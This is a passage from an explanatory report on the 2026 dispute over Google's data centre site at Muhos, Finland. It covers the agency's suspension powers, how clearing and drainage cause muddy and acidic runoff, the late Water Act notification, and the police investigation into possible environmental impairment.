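The legal basis LVV cited also shows how limited its notice was. LVV relied on section 32(2) of the EIA Act, whose current wording appears in Suomen säädöskokoelma's *Laki ympäristövaikutusten arviointimenettelystä annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2025). The subsection provides only that LVV "guides and supervises the implementation of this Act". That is a good basis for telling a developer what the agency thinks the law requires, but the subsection contains no power to stop work and does not mention fines.

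LVV's power to stop work comes from section 35, which allows it to suspend a project under threat of a fine, but only if the project needs no permit. Tuike's assessment programme for Otanmäki, on ymparisto.fi, has sections on an environmental permit and on permits under the Building Act and the Water Act. Read literally, section 35 therefore does not seem to apply. LVV could reply that the clearing itself needed no permit, which is close to Google's argument, but it would then have to treat the clearing and the data centre as separate projects. That would be difficult at Otanmäki, where the felling was under 200 hectares.

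LVV appears to have allowed for this when it said it would consider compulsion either under the EIA Act or under "applicable special legislation", meaning the laws that govern particular kinds of work. The Water Act, for example, might have allowed it to act on the ditches. Under the Building Act, enforcement would fall to the municipality's building control authority, which had confirmed the works in June.

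Because Tuike complied, LVV never had to choose between these routes. The halt was therefore formally voluntary, though Tuike agreed to it under a credible threat. If Tuike had refused, the result would probably have been a legal dispute in which LVV had good arguments about the purpose of the Act and weaker ones about its own powers.

### Google's reply and apology

On 6 October, Google promised to follow the authorities' instructions and offered to replant part of the Muhos site, according to Kiviranta (2026) in *Google lupaa toimia viranomaisten ohjeiden mukaan ja istuttaa puita*. It replied formally on 14 October, the last day LVV had allowed. By then work had stopped at both sites, nine days before the final deadline. Google promised to resume work only after the EIAs were complete, according to Rahko (2026) in *Google ilmoittaa jatkavansa töitä Muhoksella ja Kajaanissa vasta ympäristövaikutusten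 arvioinnin valmistuttua*. It also said it took the matter extremely seriously and wanted to resolve it quickly and lawfully.

The company did not concede the legal point, but its tone had changed since September, when Tuike had called its approach entirely legal. In October Google described what it had understood and whom it had consulted. This defended its good faith but left open the possibility that it was wrong.

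Antti Järvinen, the head of Google in Finland, apologised for the felling without admitting that it was unlawful. He maintained that the company had acted on its best understanding of the law at the time. That claim is hard to reconcile with the felling after May, when the company knew that LVV disagreed.

### The state of the assessment reports

LVV expected both assessment reports during 2026. The EIA at Muhos was still incomplete on 24 November, but Tuike may have submitted its report by then, because the procedure continues after the developer files the report.

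Filing the reports will not alone allow work to restart. Under the 2017 Act, the public and other authorities have 30 to 60 days to comment on an assessment report, and the supervising authority then has up to two months to issue a reasoned conclusion. If Tuike filed at the end of December and LVV used all its time, the EIA would end between about the end of March and early May 2027. LVV could finish sooner, but it could also find the report inadequate and require additions, which would mean another consultation.

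## Muddy and acidic water from the site, August to November 2026

Work at Muhos stopped in October, but rain kept washing mud from the cleared ground towards the Oulujoki, as it had since August. Tuike's own monitoring also showed signs that the water was becoming acidic. Felling adds to the mud, but the kind of acid LVV suspects comes from digging and draining, and this difference matters for the two cases.

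### How clearing and ditching make runoff muddy

A living forest returns much of the rain to the air. Some evaporates from needles and branches before it reaches the ground, and the trees draw up more through their roots and release it as vapour. Without trees, that water stays in the soil or runs off. Every 10 millimetres of rain that the trees would have returned to the air amounts to 33,000 cubic metres over 330 hectares. The water table rises, so the ground fills up sooner and a smaller storm is enough to flood the ditches.

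An ordinary clear-cut has this effect too, but it leaves most of the moss, roots and litter in place, and they hold the soil together. At Muhos the contractors also stripped topsoil and built roads. On bare ground, raindrops knock grains loose and runoff carries them away. Heavy machines also compact the soil, so less water soaks in and more runs off.

Ditches can bring water to a stream within hours when it might otherwise have seeped through the ground for weeks, so the flow after a storm is higher and faster. Faster water carries larger grains. It also erodes the sides of new ditches, where plants have not yet taken root, and this adds mud to the water.

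How far the mud travels depends mostly on grain size. In still water, a grain of fine sand 0.1 millimetres across sinks one metre in about two minutes. A clay particle a fiftieth of that width takes three or four days, because sinking speed is proportional to the square of the diameter. A small settling pond therefore catches the sand but not the clay, so the water downstream stays cloudy.

Mud does much of its harm where it settles. Salmon and trout bury their eggs in gravel, and fine sediment fills the gaps between the stones, blocking the flow of oxygen-rich water that the eggs need. The sediment also carries phosphorus, which feeds algae.

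### How drained soil becomes acidic

Some Finnish soils and rocks contain iron sulphide, often as the mineral pyrite. Below the water table pyrite does little harm, because almost no oxygen reaches it. A ditch lowers the water table around it, air enters the pores of the soil, and the pyrite reacts with oxygen and water:

4FeS₂ + 15O₂ + 14H₂O → 4Fe(OH)₃ + 8H₂SO₄

The products are iron hydroxide, a rust-coloured sludge, and sulphuric acid. One kilogram of pyrite can yield about 1.6 kilograms of acid, so even a little sulphur in the soil can produce a lot of acid. In a hypothetical example, a hectare of soil drained to a depth of one metre weighs 16,000 tonnes and contains 0.1% sulphur as pyrite. If all of the pyrite reacted, it would produce about 49 tonnes of sulphuric acid, which would take about 50 tonnes of pure limestone to neutralise.

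The full reaction usually takes years and continues after digging stops, as long as air can reach the sulphide. Heaps of excavated soil react faster because they are exposed to the air. Acid builds up during dry spells and the next heavy rain washes it out, so the most acidic water often comes in short bursts.

Felling alone tends to raise the water table, which keeps the sulphide wet. If sulphide has made the water at Muhos acidic, the ditches and excavations are therefore the likely cause, and the felling probably contributed little.

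The acid also dissolves aluminium from ordinary soil minerals, and it can dissolve nickel, zinc and copper from black schist. The Terrafame mine at Sotkamo, near Kajaani, extracts nickel and zinc from this kind of rock.

Acid and aluminium together are worse for fish than acid alone. Fish use their gills to breathe and to regulate the salt in their blood. Dissolved aluminium collects on the gills and irritates them, so the fish lose salt and can suffocate. On the pH scale, 7 is neutral and each step down means ten times the acidity. Salmon and trout begin to suffer below roughly pH 5.5, and their eggs and newly hatched fry are the most sensitive. Rivers on Finland's west coast, where acid sulphate soils are common, have had mass fish deaths when heavy rain followed a dry summer.

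Peat can make water acidic without any sulphide. Decaying plants form humic acids, which drain out of the peat and colour the water brown. Much of the Muhos site was drained peatland, so its ditches may have carried mildly acidic water long before Tuike arrived. A laboratory can usually tell the two sources apart, because sulphide leaves a lot of sulphate and dissolved metal in the water, while peat leaves dissolved organic matter and little sulphate.

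### The first reports in August

Muhos had a lot of rain in late summer. On 12 August the municipal manager, Kimmo Hinno, emailed the technical director, Mikko Kari, that someone from Google's site had been in touch about stormwater problems. Hinno added that it was presumably the municipality's job to channel the water away safely. Demokraatti reported that the email was among the documents STT obtained.

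In August, managing the stormwater was mainly Tuike's duty, so Hinno was at most partly right about whose job it was. As a rule, whoever is responsible for a property must manage the stormwater that forms there. Municipalities have to organise stormwater management mainly in areas with a detailed plan. The plan for the data centre was not yet legally final, and Kari said the stormwater systems in it did not exist.

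When STT phoned in late October, Hinno recalled telling Google that it had to start taking action, and declined to say more. Kari said municipal representatives had discussed the problem with the developer and visited the site. The municipality had trusted those in charge of the project to plan and carry out the work properly. Kari also thought the press had made a huge fuss over "brown water in one ditch".

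In August, LVV received a report that water carrying solid matter was flowing from the site into the Oulujoki. On 28 August, 16 days after Hinno's email, LVV attended a site meeting to find out what was happening, and it sent Tuike written questions. The company replied on 2 September that in August it had begun measures to channel the water, but did not give the exact date.

That date would help show what went wrong. If Tuike dug the ditches before the heavy rain, they may have helped cause the trouble that Hinno described on 12 August, but if it dug them afterwards, they look more like a hurried response to it. Google's account of its dealings with the building control authority in June shows only that ditches were already part of the plan, not when Tuike dug them.

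### Drinking water and local harm

By October the muddy water had become a public dispute. In *Googlen datakeskustyömaa Muhoksella on pysäytetty, mutta savivesi valuu yhä oululaisten käyttöveteen*, Helaakoski (2026) described how Antti Jakonen, a Muhos activist who had documented the discharges for weeks, filled a bottle with ditch water that looked like weak cocoa. Helaakoski wrote that humus from the forest soil explained the brown colour, but that the water should not have been cloudy.

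Kari's remark about brown water therefore does not address the complaint. Brown streams are normal in northern Finland, but cloudy water suggests that soil particles are washing in. However, a bottle of water from one ditch does not show how much soil reached the river.

According to Helaakoski's headline, muddy water was running into the water supply of Oulu, which draws its water from the Oulujoki. Two days later Juha Hiltula, director of the water utility Oulun Vesi, said that the felling had not affected the quality of the city's drinking water at all (Lilja, 2026, *"Juomavedessä ei todellakaan ole vikaa", puhahtaa Oulun Veden johtaja*).

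Both claims can be true, because the headline was about the river and Hiltula was talking about treated water. Waterworks that use river water remove particles and humus before supplying it. The river also dilutes the runoff. It carries roughly 250 cubic metres a second on average, so 33,000 cubic metres of extra runoff equals just over two minutes of its flow. Hiltula had an obvious interest in reassuring customers, but the claim is plausible.

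Dilution in the Oulujoki does not protect the small ditches and streams between the site and the river. Lilja also interviewed Anne Tolvanen of Luonnonvarakeskus, the natural resources institute, who considered the effects local but wanted immediate repairs, including dams on the site. Local damage can still be severe, since a stream could lose its fish to silt or acid while the Oulujoki barely changed.

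The fish farm at Montta may be an exception. If the runoff joins the river upstream of the farm's intake, short bursts of muddy or acidic water are a greater concern for the farm than for Oulu's residents.

Björn Klöve, professor of water engineering at the University of Oulu, did not consider the muddiness decisive. According to Aitoaho (2026), in *Datakeskuksen työmaa samensi Muhoksen vedet*, the important factors are what kind of soil the work exposes, how the water leaves the area, and what kind of water body receives it. The soil at Muhos is a problem because of the black schist, but the water ends up in a large river, which helps.

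Klöve also said that a project of this size needs particular care with water, and that the runoff risks can be identified before earthworks begin. The authorities had asked Tuike to investigate the soil in 2025, as part of the unfinished assessment.

### What the Water Act requires before ditching

Under the Water Act, the person responsible for drainage that is more than minor must notify the state supervisory authority at least 60 days before starting, so that the authority has time to examine the plan and intervene. If the drainage may pollute a body of water, the project needs a permit. LVV now handles both notifications and permits, and Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus told Tuike in November 2025 that permit applications would go to LVV.

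In September, Tuike filed a ditching notification for about nine kilometres of new ditches, most of which it had already dug, according to Koskela (2026), in *LVV on tehnyt poliisille tutkintapyynnön Googlen Muhoksen datakeskushankkeesta*. LVV said that Tuike should have filed it at least 60 days before starting. No court has considered that view, but the dates strongly support it. If the ditching began in August, as the company's reply of 2 September suggests, the notification was due in June, or by 2 July at the latest. Even if Tuike filed on 1 September, the 60 days would have run until 31 October, more than two weeks after Tuike confirmed that work had stopped.

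The building control authority confirmed the works in June, but its confirmation does not replace this notification, because that authority deals with the Building Act. Because the notification was filed late, LVV could not ask for changes while the ditches were still being planned. By September it could only ask for repairs.

Nine kilometres of new ditches is modest for 330 hectares. It comes to about 27 metres a hectare, roughly a tenth of what foresters dig when they drain a peatland with ditches 40 metres apart. The old forestry ditches on the site may well have been longer in total. But acidification depends more on the depth of the ditches and the type of soil than on length, and the new ditches may go deeper, into soil that the old ones left wet, because a building site has to be drier than a forest.

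### LVV's findings of 22 October

On 22 October LVV announced that the notification was inadequate. Koskela reported LVV's reasons, which were that the site lies in an area influenced by a black schist deposit and that the monitoring results Tuike had supplied already showed changes pointing to acidification. Demokraatti reported that LVV attributed these changes to the ditches and other digging and drainage on the site.

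The official documents point more to sulphide than to peat as the cause. In 2025 the environmental office for the Oulu region said that black schist needs the same caution as acid sulphate soil. In its notification, Tuike proposed liming the soil and building lime filter dams, which also fits this explanation and suggests that the company was preparing for acidic water by September.

The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. LVV reported the direction of the change but not its size, and STT's account of the results includes no pH, sulphate or metal readings. Heavy rain can also lower the pH of peatland ditches by washing humic acids out of the peat, and the late summer was wet. Sulphate readings from before and after the digging would help to distinguish the two causes. For now, sulphide is the more likely explanation because the geological map shows black schist beneath the site and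 the work included the kind of digging that sets off the reaction.

LVV said that liming and lime filter dams would not be enough on their own to prevent acidic, metal-bearing runoff from forming. The chemistry supports this, because lime neutralises acid that already exists. A lime filter dam is a bank of crushed limestone that water seeps through, and it works less well as mud and iron sludge coat the stones. Preventing the acid from forming means keeping air away from the sulphide by leaving it under water or covering it, which conflicts with a builder's desire for dry ground.

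LVV also expected solid matter and nutrients to wash off the site. Janne Kärkkäinen, head of its water environment unit, said the available information did not show with enough certainty that the methods in the notification could prevent and control the effects on water. The burden was on Tuike to show that the methods would work.

LVV told Tuike to apply for a permit under the Water Act and to submit a detailed water management plan by 5 November. If the plan did not arrive, LVV could demand it under threat of a conditional fine. On the same day the agency announced its request for a police investigation.

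### The extension and the decision of 24 November

*Google sai lisäaikaa Muhoksen vesienhallintaselvityksen toimittamiseen* (Rahko, 2026) reported on 5 November that LVV had extended Tuike's deadline. The agency considered the plan demanding to prepare and accepted that Tuike needed longer to do it carefully.

Two weeks was short for planning the drainage of a site this size, particularly if the earlier plan had failed for lack of detail. But during the delay, autumn rain was adding to the muddy water on the site.

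On 24 November LVV concluded that Tuike's new plan described its measures specifically enough to prevent harm such as water pollution, Demokraatti reported. Tuike could carry out strictly necessary water management measures, including its planned embankments to the extent they were needed. All other construction remained on hold.

The decision to allow ditching at Muhos was meant to protect the water during the halt, though Demokraatti's headline, that Google "may do ditching work", makes it sound like a partial restart. The suspension notice had covered ditching and earthmoving, but keeping the mud on the site requires some of both. Embankments can hold water back long enough for the heavier grains to settle. They may also keep the ground wetter, which would slow the formation of acid.

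In October, LVV had said that the project needed a permit under the Water Act, which has to wait until the EIA ends. The November decision seems to be a way of dealing with the runoff in the meantime, and it does not mean that LVV had approved the nine kilometres of ditches.

LVV also required a certified sampler to take the water samples for the monitoring. Until then, the evidence of acidification had come from results that Tuike supplied, and the company has an interest in what they show. Certification makes careless sampling less likely and the results harder to dispute, but it does not make the sampler independent of whoever pays for the work.

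The agency recommended, but did not require, that Tuike add data from automatic measuring stations to its reports. This may be the more useful of the two measures, because acid and mud often arrive in bursts after rain. Continuous measurement will usually record these bursts, while samples taken every few weeks can easily miss them.

The spring thaw of 2027 will probably be the hardest test of the plan. More snow collects on open ground than under trees, and it melts faster there, so several months of precipitation can run off in a few weeks. The EIA could end at about the same time, in which case Tuike might be preparing to restart work when runoff from the site is highest.

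## The criminal investigation, from October 2026

### From one request to five

On Friday 2 October 2026, four days before LVV issued its suspension notice, a private person asked the Oulu police to look into the preparatory work at Muhos. This is the earliest known request for a police investigation. Police opened a preliminary inquiry and asked LVV for a statement, according to Kaleva's *IL* (2026), which relayed a report by the tabloid Iltalehti on 7 October.

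Finnish police use a preliminary inquiry (*esiselvitys*) to find out whether there is reason to suspect an offence. If there is, they must open a pre-trial investigation. At Muhos they needed LVV's view because the lawfulness of the ditching depends on notifications and permits that LVV handles.

By 14 October the police had received a second request for an investigation. They were considering whether there was reason to suspect impairment of the environment, among other things (Kemppainen, 2026, *Oulun poliisille on tehty kaksi tutkintapyyntöä Googlen Muhos-hankkeesta*). This was at least eight days before LVV announced a request of its own.

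LVV announced its request to the police on 22 October, the same day as its critical findings about the ditches. Koskela reported that LVV would not say what the request contained because the law on official documents makes it secret. The request probably relied on the same findings, but nobody outside LVV and the police can check this.

By the next day the police had received three requests for investigation, all concerning Tuike. Two came from private persons, so the third was LVV's. At least one alleged a breach of the Water Act, according to *Googlen Muhos-hankkeesta yhteensä kolme tutkintapyyntöä poliisille* (Koskela, 2026). According to the article's summary, the preliminary inquiry would begin the following week, which conflicts with the report of 7 October. The police may have meant that they would take up the newest request then.

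*Poliisi aloittaa rikostutkinnan Googlen Muhoksen datakeskushankkeesta* (Rahko, 2026) reports that the police opened the pre-trial investigation that week on the basis of LVV's request. They announced it on Thursday 29 October, by which time they had five requests.

Anyone can request a police investigation, so the number of requests is weak evidence of the strength of the case. LVV's request was stronger evidence because the agency had the ditching notification and Tuike's monitoring results. Finnish environmental supervisors generally have to report a suspected offence to the police unless it is minor, whether or not the company is cooperating, so the request does not show that LVV had given up on voluntary correction.

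### What the police are examining

The police announced that preliminary information showed "ambiguities and deficiencies in drainage and water management" at Tuike's site, according to the translation quoted in *Finnish police investigate Google Finland data centre site at Muhos* (Stanciuc, 2026). Pakanen told Lehto and Luoma that the police were examining a possible breach of the Water Act and any resulting damage.

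The police have not publicly named any individual as a suspect. A Google spokesperson said the company would cooperate with the investigation and was responding to enquiries from LVV and other authorities.

The police were investigating drainage and water management, but many headlines were about the trees. UNN, a Ukrainian news agency, wrote that Finnish police were investigating Google over the felling of forest for data centres. One version of Lehto and Luoma's report had "land clearance" in its headline, although its text described the investigation correctly.

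The police have not named tree felling as a suspected offence, so "investigated over tree felling" is imprecise. The felling still has some relevance to the investigation. It increases runoff, so investigators will need to know when each part of the forest was felled to explain the water that left the site. The police have also said they may add other offences, and the private requests, whose full contents are not public, may well complain about the trees.

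The drainage makes a more promising criminal case than the felling, because a court can convict only if the accused broke a rule that was clear enough at the time. The Water Act sets explicit duties for drainage, whereas the EIA Act does not expressly ban early felling. LVV can rely on the EIA Act's purpose when it calls for a halt, but a prosecutor would find it much harder to base a conviction on that purpose alone.

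### The offence in the Criminal Code

The suspected offence, impairment of the environment (*ympäristön turmeleminen*), is in chapter 48, section 1 of the Criminal Code. Some English-language outlets translate it as "environmental degradation", such as Telecompaper in *Finnish police probe potential environmental degradation at Google data centre project site*.

The part of the section that best fits muddy or acidic runoff has four elements. Three of them appear in the text published by the state's legal database, Finlex's *Laki rikoslain 48 luvun 1 §:n muuttamisesta* (2021):

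- **Release:** someone puts, releases or leaves an object, a substance, radiation or something similar in the environment.
- **Unlawfulness:** they do so contrary to a law, a regulation or an official order, without a permit that the law requires, or in breach of a permit's conditions.
- **Fault:** they act intentionally or through gross negligence.

The remaining element is that the act must be of a kind that tends to pollute the environment, change it for the worse in a comparable way, litter it or endanger health. The section also covers unlawfully altering the environment in other ways, if the harm is as serious as pollution. A prosecutor might apply that rule to the digging itself, or to the felling if it turned out to be unlawful.

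The Code grades the offence by the seriousness of the harm and the degree of fault.

| Offence | What sets it apart | Penalty for an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Impairment of the environment | Intent or gross negligence | Fine or up to two years in prison |
| Aggravated impairment | Particularly serious damage or danger, or defiance of an authority's order, and an act that is aggravated as a whole | Four months to six years in prison |
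| Environmental infraction | An act that is minor as a whole | Fine or up to six months in prison |
| Negligent impairment | Ordinary negligence, but particularly serious damage or danger | Fine or up to one year in prison |

The police are investigating the basic offence. They can change the classification as evidence comes in, and the prosecutor decides it again when considering charges. If the harm turned out to be local and brief, the classification could drop to environmental infraction. The aggravated offence looks unlikely on the published facts, because nobody has reported lasting damage over a wide area and Tuike stopped work when LVV asked it to.

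### What investigators would have to prove

**The release** is probably the easiest element to establish in outline. By August, LVV had a report of muddy water reaching the Oulujoki. Soil particles in water count as a substance, as do acid and dissolved metals.

It is harder to show how much of the water's colour and acidity came from Tuike's work. The old forestry ditches and the peat could account for part of both, so investigators need samples from before the digging to compare with later ones. If nobody took such samples in the right ditches, investigators could use similar streams nearby that the work did not affect, but that comparison would be easier to dispute.

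The police also have to work on a site that keeps changing. LVV has allowed Tuike to build embankments to control the runoff, which is a sensible way to protect the river but alters the drainage they are investigating. Maps, photographs and samples from before those works will be hard to replace.

Whether the release of mud into the river was unlawful depends largely on what the Water Act required when the contractors dug the ditches. The late notification is the best-documented failure, but missing a deadline is not the same as releasing something unlawfully. The same ditches might have sent the same mud into the river even if Tuike had filed on time. The Water Act also has its own lesser offences for breaches that do not amount to offences under the Criminal Code.

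A missing permit would connect the breach to the harm more directly. LVV told Tuike on 22 October to apply for one. Investigators would have to show that the drainage needed a permit when the work began, based on what Tuike could have known then, and not only once monitoring showed signs of acidification. The 2025 warnings about black schist support the view that it did.

Google's statement that its work complied with its permits does not settle this point, because a company can comply with every permit it holds and still lack one it needs.

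To establish **the likely consequence**, the prosecution has to show that a release of this kind tends to cause harm. It does not have to prove that fish died or that anyone's drinking water became unsafe, so the water utility's assurance that Oulu's tap water was unaffected is not a complete defence. Pakanen's reference to resulting damage goes beyond this minimum, but actual damage is relevant because it affects the seriousness of the offence, the sentence and any compensation.

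Dilution matters more to the defence. If the runoff made a ditch cloudy for a few days but barely changed any stream or the river, a court might find the offence minor or unproven. The effects were probably greatest in the small streams between the site and the Oulujoki, so investigators need measurements from those streams. Tuike's own results will be useful and hard for the company to dismiss, but the police will want independent ones too. Much of the police's expert advice may come from LVV, which asked for the investigation, so the defence will probably look for other experts.

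**Fault** is likely to be the most disputed element. In Finnish law a person intends a result if they aim at it or regard it as certain or quite probable. Gross negligence is a serious failure of care, which a court assesses by weighing together how important the duty was, how likely the harm was, and whether the person knowingly took the risk.

Nothing published suggests that anyone wanted mud or acid to leave the site, so gross negligence is a more natural allegation than intent. Tuike had the ELY Centre's warnings about the soils from November 2025. Tuike's September notification proposed lime treatment, so someone at the company or its consultants took acidic runoff seriously by then. If they had recognised the danger earlier and let the digging go ahead without precautions, that would be strong evidence against them.

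The same proposal could help the defence, because it shows an attempt to deal with the problem. Tuike also says it began channelling the water in August. A plan that LVV finds inadequate is not necessarily grossly negligent, particularly if competent engineers recommended it. The police will want to see the engineers' advice and find out whether anyone overruled it.

Google's worry about delay, which Uusitalo reported in November, suggests a motive for hurrying, but the negotiator's email in May was about the EIA and does not show what anyone knew about the ditches. The municipal manager's email of 12 August is more relevant because it shows that someone at the site knew of stormwater problems by then. Investigators will therefore ask how much ditching followed and what the site managers did to contain the water.

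Google may also argue that it believed the work was lawful. Ignorance of the law is rarely an excuse in Finland, but a court can acquit someone whose mistake was manifestly excusable, for example because an authority gave them wrong advice. The building control authority's confirmation in June, which included ditches, best supports this argument. However, a court could expect a large developer with consultants to know that drainage also falls under the Water Act.

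The prosecution would have to prove every element beyond reasonable doubt. The published facts explain why the police opened an investigation, but the late notification is the only part of the case that the documents nearly settle.

### The company, its managers and its contractors

Under Finnish criminal law, responsibility falls first on individuals for their acts, rather than on companies. For environmental offences, the Criminal Code holds responsible the person whose duty it was to prevent the breach. A court considers that person's position, the nature and extent of their powers, and their part in creating the unlawful situation or letting it continue.

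The person operating an excavator is therefore not necessarily responsible for a ditch. An operator who follows a plan in good faith may have no reason to know that a notification is missing. In a case like this, responsibility more likely lies with whoever decided when to start, whoever had the task of obtaining permits, or whoever ran the site when the muddy water appeared. They might work for Tuike, a contractor or a consulting firm. Job titles alone will not show who could have stopped the work, so investigators will also need contracts, minutes and messages.

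A case at Suomussalmi, east of Muhos, illustrates the difficulty of assigning responsibility. In August 2024, forest machines working for the company Stora Enso drove repeatedly through the Hukkajoki river and killed thousands of protected freshwater pearl mussels. The drivers, their employer and the company that ordered the felling each controlled a different part of the work. More parties were probably involved at Muhos, because drainage has to be designed as well as dug.

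A company can receive a corporate fine if someone in its management took part in the offence or allowed it, or if the company did not take the care needed to prevent it. The offender can be an employee or a contractor acting on the company's behalf, so Tuike could be fined even if another firm dug the ditches. A contractor could also be fined for failures in its own operations.

A court can fine a company even if investigators never identify the individual responsible. This rule matters in large projects, where several people may each have played a small part in a bad decision. The prosecutor still has to prove that someone committed the offence in the company's operations.

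The company in whose operations the offence took place would pay any such fine. At Muhos that appears to be Tuike, the developer, and not automatically Google or its owner Alphabet. The police would need evidence of decisions made elsewhere in the group to extend the case to another company.

### The size of the corporate fine

The corporate fine has long ranged from 850 to 850,000 euros. The court sets the amount based on the seriousness of the failure, management's role and the company's finances. It can also confiscate whatever the company gained from the offence, which may include money saved by skipping precautions.

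The maximum fine is small for a project of this size. It equals about 3% of what Google paid for its land at Muhos and Kajaani, and less than 0.01% of the 13 billion euros the company plans to invest in Finland. If convicted, Google would probably suffer more from damage to its reputation and its dealings with permit authorities than from the fine.

An EU directive on protecting the environment through criminal law, adopted in April 2024, is meant to change this. For most of the serious offences it covers, member states must set the maximum fine for companies to at least 5% of worldwide turnover or 40 million euros. For the rest, the maximum must be at least 3% or 24 million euros.

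Finland had until 21 May 2026 to bring its law into line, the justice ministry noted in a request for comments that February (Justitieministeriet, 2026). The ministry had appointed a working group on 21 May 2024. The group's draft would have raised the ordinary maximum corporate fine to 3 million euros, according to the National Bureau of Investigation (Keskusrikospoliisi, 2026). The bureau supported tougher penalties, partly because they would let police use more investigative powers, such as telecommunications surveillance.

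The National Police Board agreed, arguing that large international companies now operate in Finland and the law has to be able to respond to offenders with that much money (Poliisihallitus, 2026). Others objected that the increase would also apply to offences outside the directive, especially breaches of workplace safety. The ministry's summary of the responses, *Genomförande av miljöbrottsdirektivet* (Oikeusministeriö, 2026), is dated 18 June, four weeks after the deadline, and still describes the proposal as a draft.

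Parliament had dealt with a different change to chapter 48 earlier that year. According to Eduskunta's *Punkt i protokollet PR 5/2026 rd* (2026), a record of the plenary debate, the government's proposal only updated references to EU legislation in section 1 and made minor additions to what is punishable. It did not implement the new directive.

The higher range is therefore very unlikely to apply at Muhos. Contractors started felling in March 2026 and had dug most of the new ditches by the time Tuike notified LVV in September. The proposal was still a draft in mid-June, so it could have covered that work only if it had passed through Parliament and taken effect over the summer. A later law could not raise the penalty, because Finnish courts apply the law in force at the time of the act unless a newer one is more lenient. The EU directive does not increase anyone's criminal liability until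 national law puts it into effect.

The timing may also matter for the felling. The directive requires member states to criminalise carrying out, without development consent, certain projects covered by the EU's impact assessment rules, where this causes or is likely to cause substantial damage. A Finnish offence on that model could fit early site clearance better than the present section 1 does, but it would apply only to future projects.

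### How long such cases take

Environmental investigations in Finland can last for years. The ELY Centre found illegally dumped waste at the Orivesi gold mine in southern Finland during an inspection in October 2018. Police took seven and a half years to get the case nearly ready for the prosecutor, according to Mining Metal News' *Hundreds of tonnes of illegal waste dumped in Finnish gold mine*. They suspected 16 managers of the aggravated offence, who had worked for companies including the miners Outokumpu and Dragon Mining and subcontractors.

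The investigator, Joni Länsipuro, said there were differing views on what was permitted and who was ultimately responsible. The same disputes are likely at Muhos. But the Muhos investigation should be much shorter, because the drainage there took months and had one developer, while the dumping at Orivesi went on for decades under successive owners.

An investigation can lead to convictions, as it did at the Talvivaara mine in Sotkamo, now run by the state-owned company Terrafame. A waste pond there leaked metal-bearing water in November 2012. In 2016 the Kainuu District Court fined managers and the mining company, which had already gone bankrupt. The corporate fine was well below the maximum. The Rovaniemi Court of Appeal later treated the offence as aggravated and gave managers suspended prison sentences, and the criminal case is now over.

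Talvivaara was a far larger pollution case than anything reported at Muhos, so it is a better guide to how long the Muhos case might take than to the sentences Tuike's managers might face. The first Talvivaara judgment came about three and a half years after the leak, and the appeal took longer still. At the same pace, a district court would rule on Muhos in early 2030.

### The timetable and the restart of construction

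The police expect a long investigation because the case is extensive, and they aim to finish it during 2027, Demokraatti reported. That would be at most 14 months after the announcement. They promised to give more information in December 2026, but no update had appeared in the press by 5 December.

In a December update, the police might add an offence, say how many people they suspect, or report only that the work continues. After they finish, the prosecutor can take several more months to decide on charges in a technical case, so a trial before 2028 is unlikely.

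Construction could resume well before then, because the police do not decide when it restarts. An LVV spokesperson told Lehto and Luoma that it was unclear how long the agency might take to grant the relevant permits.

A permit granted in 2027 would allow future work but would not make earlier ditching lawful. An acquittal would not give Tuike a permit either, since a company can be acquitted because nobody was grossly negligent and still have to change its drainage. But evidence from the investigation could affect the permit conditions. If the police established where the acidic water came from, LVV would have good reason to consider that before allowing more digging there.

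## The response in Finland and the wider data centre expansion

### Muhos still wants the data centre

Kallio (2026) reported on 13 October, in *Muhoksen päättäjiltä ei heru Googlelle tyylipisteitä, mutta kunta haluaa yhä datakeskuksen*, that local politicians in Muhos were disappointed in Google but hoped construction would restart quickly. Two of them, Tapani Ervasti and Jarmo Markkanen, thought Google's haste had not yet turned residents against the project, though this was their impression rather than a survey result.

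The municipal council approved the detailed plan for the site in March 2026, the month the felling began. In September, Vainio and Uusitalo reported that the administrative court had received an appeal against the plan. Rahko (2026) reports in *Muhoksella ja Vaalassa iloitaan Googlen miljardi-investoinneista* that the municipal manager, Kimmo Hinno, hoped for a quick ruling. The appeal is separate from the LVV and police cases and could delay construction even after the EIA is complete.

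On 10 October Helsingin Sanomat reported that Google's representatives had pressed the municipal building inspector to allow the preparatory work. Google's Antti Järvinen said he did not recognise that behaviour, according to Kaleva's *Google-pomo MTV:lle* (2026). He also said, without naming them, that authorities had known about the felling plans. If Helsingin Sanomat is right, the inspector's confirmation in June is weaker support for Google's claim that everyone agreed the work was lawful.

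In September Google promised Muhos saunas, piers and heat pumps, but the municipality did not know about the plans, according to *Google lupaa kuntalaisille saunoja ja ilmalämpöpumppuja, mutta Muhoksen kunta ei tiedä suunnitelmista* (Koskela, 2026). On 5 November, *Google lahjoittaa Muhokselle 1,1 miljoonaa aurinkopaneeleihin, akkuihin ja lämpöpumppuihin* (Kallio, 2026) reported a donation of 1.1 million euros for energy projects in municipal buildings, including planned solar panels on the ice rink and two schools. Google had announced such a programme before the felling became a public issue, so the donation was probably not a response to the criticism. It still gives the municipality another financial interest in a project that its own building control authority supervises.

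### National politicians and conservation groups

Prime Minister Petteri Orpo welcomed the investment on 9 September as "a clear testament to our strengths", eight days before the Finnish Association for Nature Conservation made its suspicions about the felling public. The environment minister, Sari Multala, who belongs to Orpo's National Coalition Party, also welcomed it. On 5 October, however, she said the felling might slow the Muhos project down, according to Leinonen (2026), in *Ministeri HS:lle*.

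Demokraatti's *USU* (2026) reported that four days later Multala called the felling a breach of duty and said the developer had not followed the law. She also said Google would face no sanction for it, because the EIA Act provides no direct way to punish a developer. A minister's opinion does not settle the legal question. Her remark about sanctions concerned the felling, and the police announced their investigation of the drainage 20 days later, so a corporate fine for the drainage remains possible.

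MPs from the Oulu electoral district were dismayed by the felling and demanded that Google pay full compensation, according to *Kansanedustajat tyrmistyivät Googlen hakkuista* (Laukka, 2026). It is unclear who would receive it. Google owned the land and the trees, so nobody else lost timber. Neighbours could claim for runoff damage if they could prove it, but for the lost habitat, the nearest equivalent to compensation would be restoring habitat elsewhere.

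The conservation association argued in *Googlen datakeskussotkujen pyykkiä pestään vielä pitkään* (2026) that Google had identified the permits and statements it needed at the start and then failed to follow the process. The planning documents support the first claim, but Google may have known that the data centre needed permits and still believed that it didn't need any to fell the forest first.

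Some of the opposition's criticism was about data centres in general. On 18 November, Maria Ohisalo, a Green member of the European Parliament, objected to the idea that data centres are an inevitable result of people using their phones. After President Alexander Stubb spoke at the start-up event Slush, Ohisalo (2026) wrote in *Datakeskus, sinun(kin) takapihallesi?* that he seemed to think the benefits outweighed the harms.

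### The citizens' initiative

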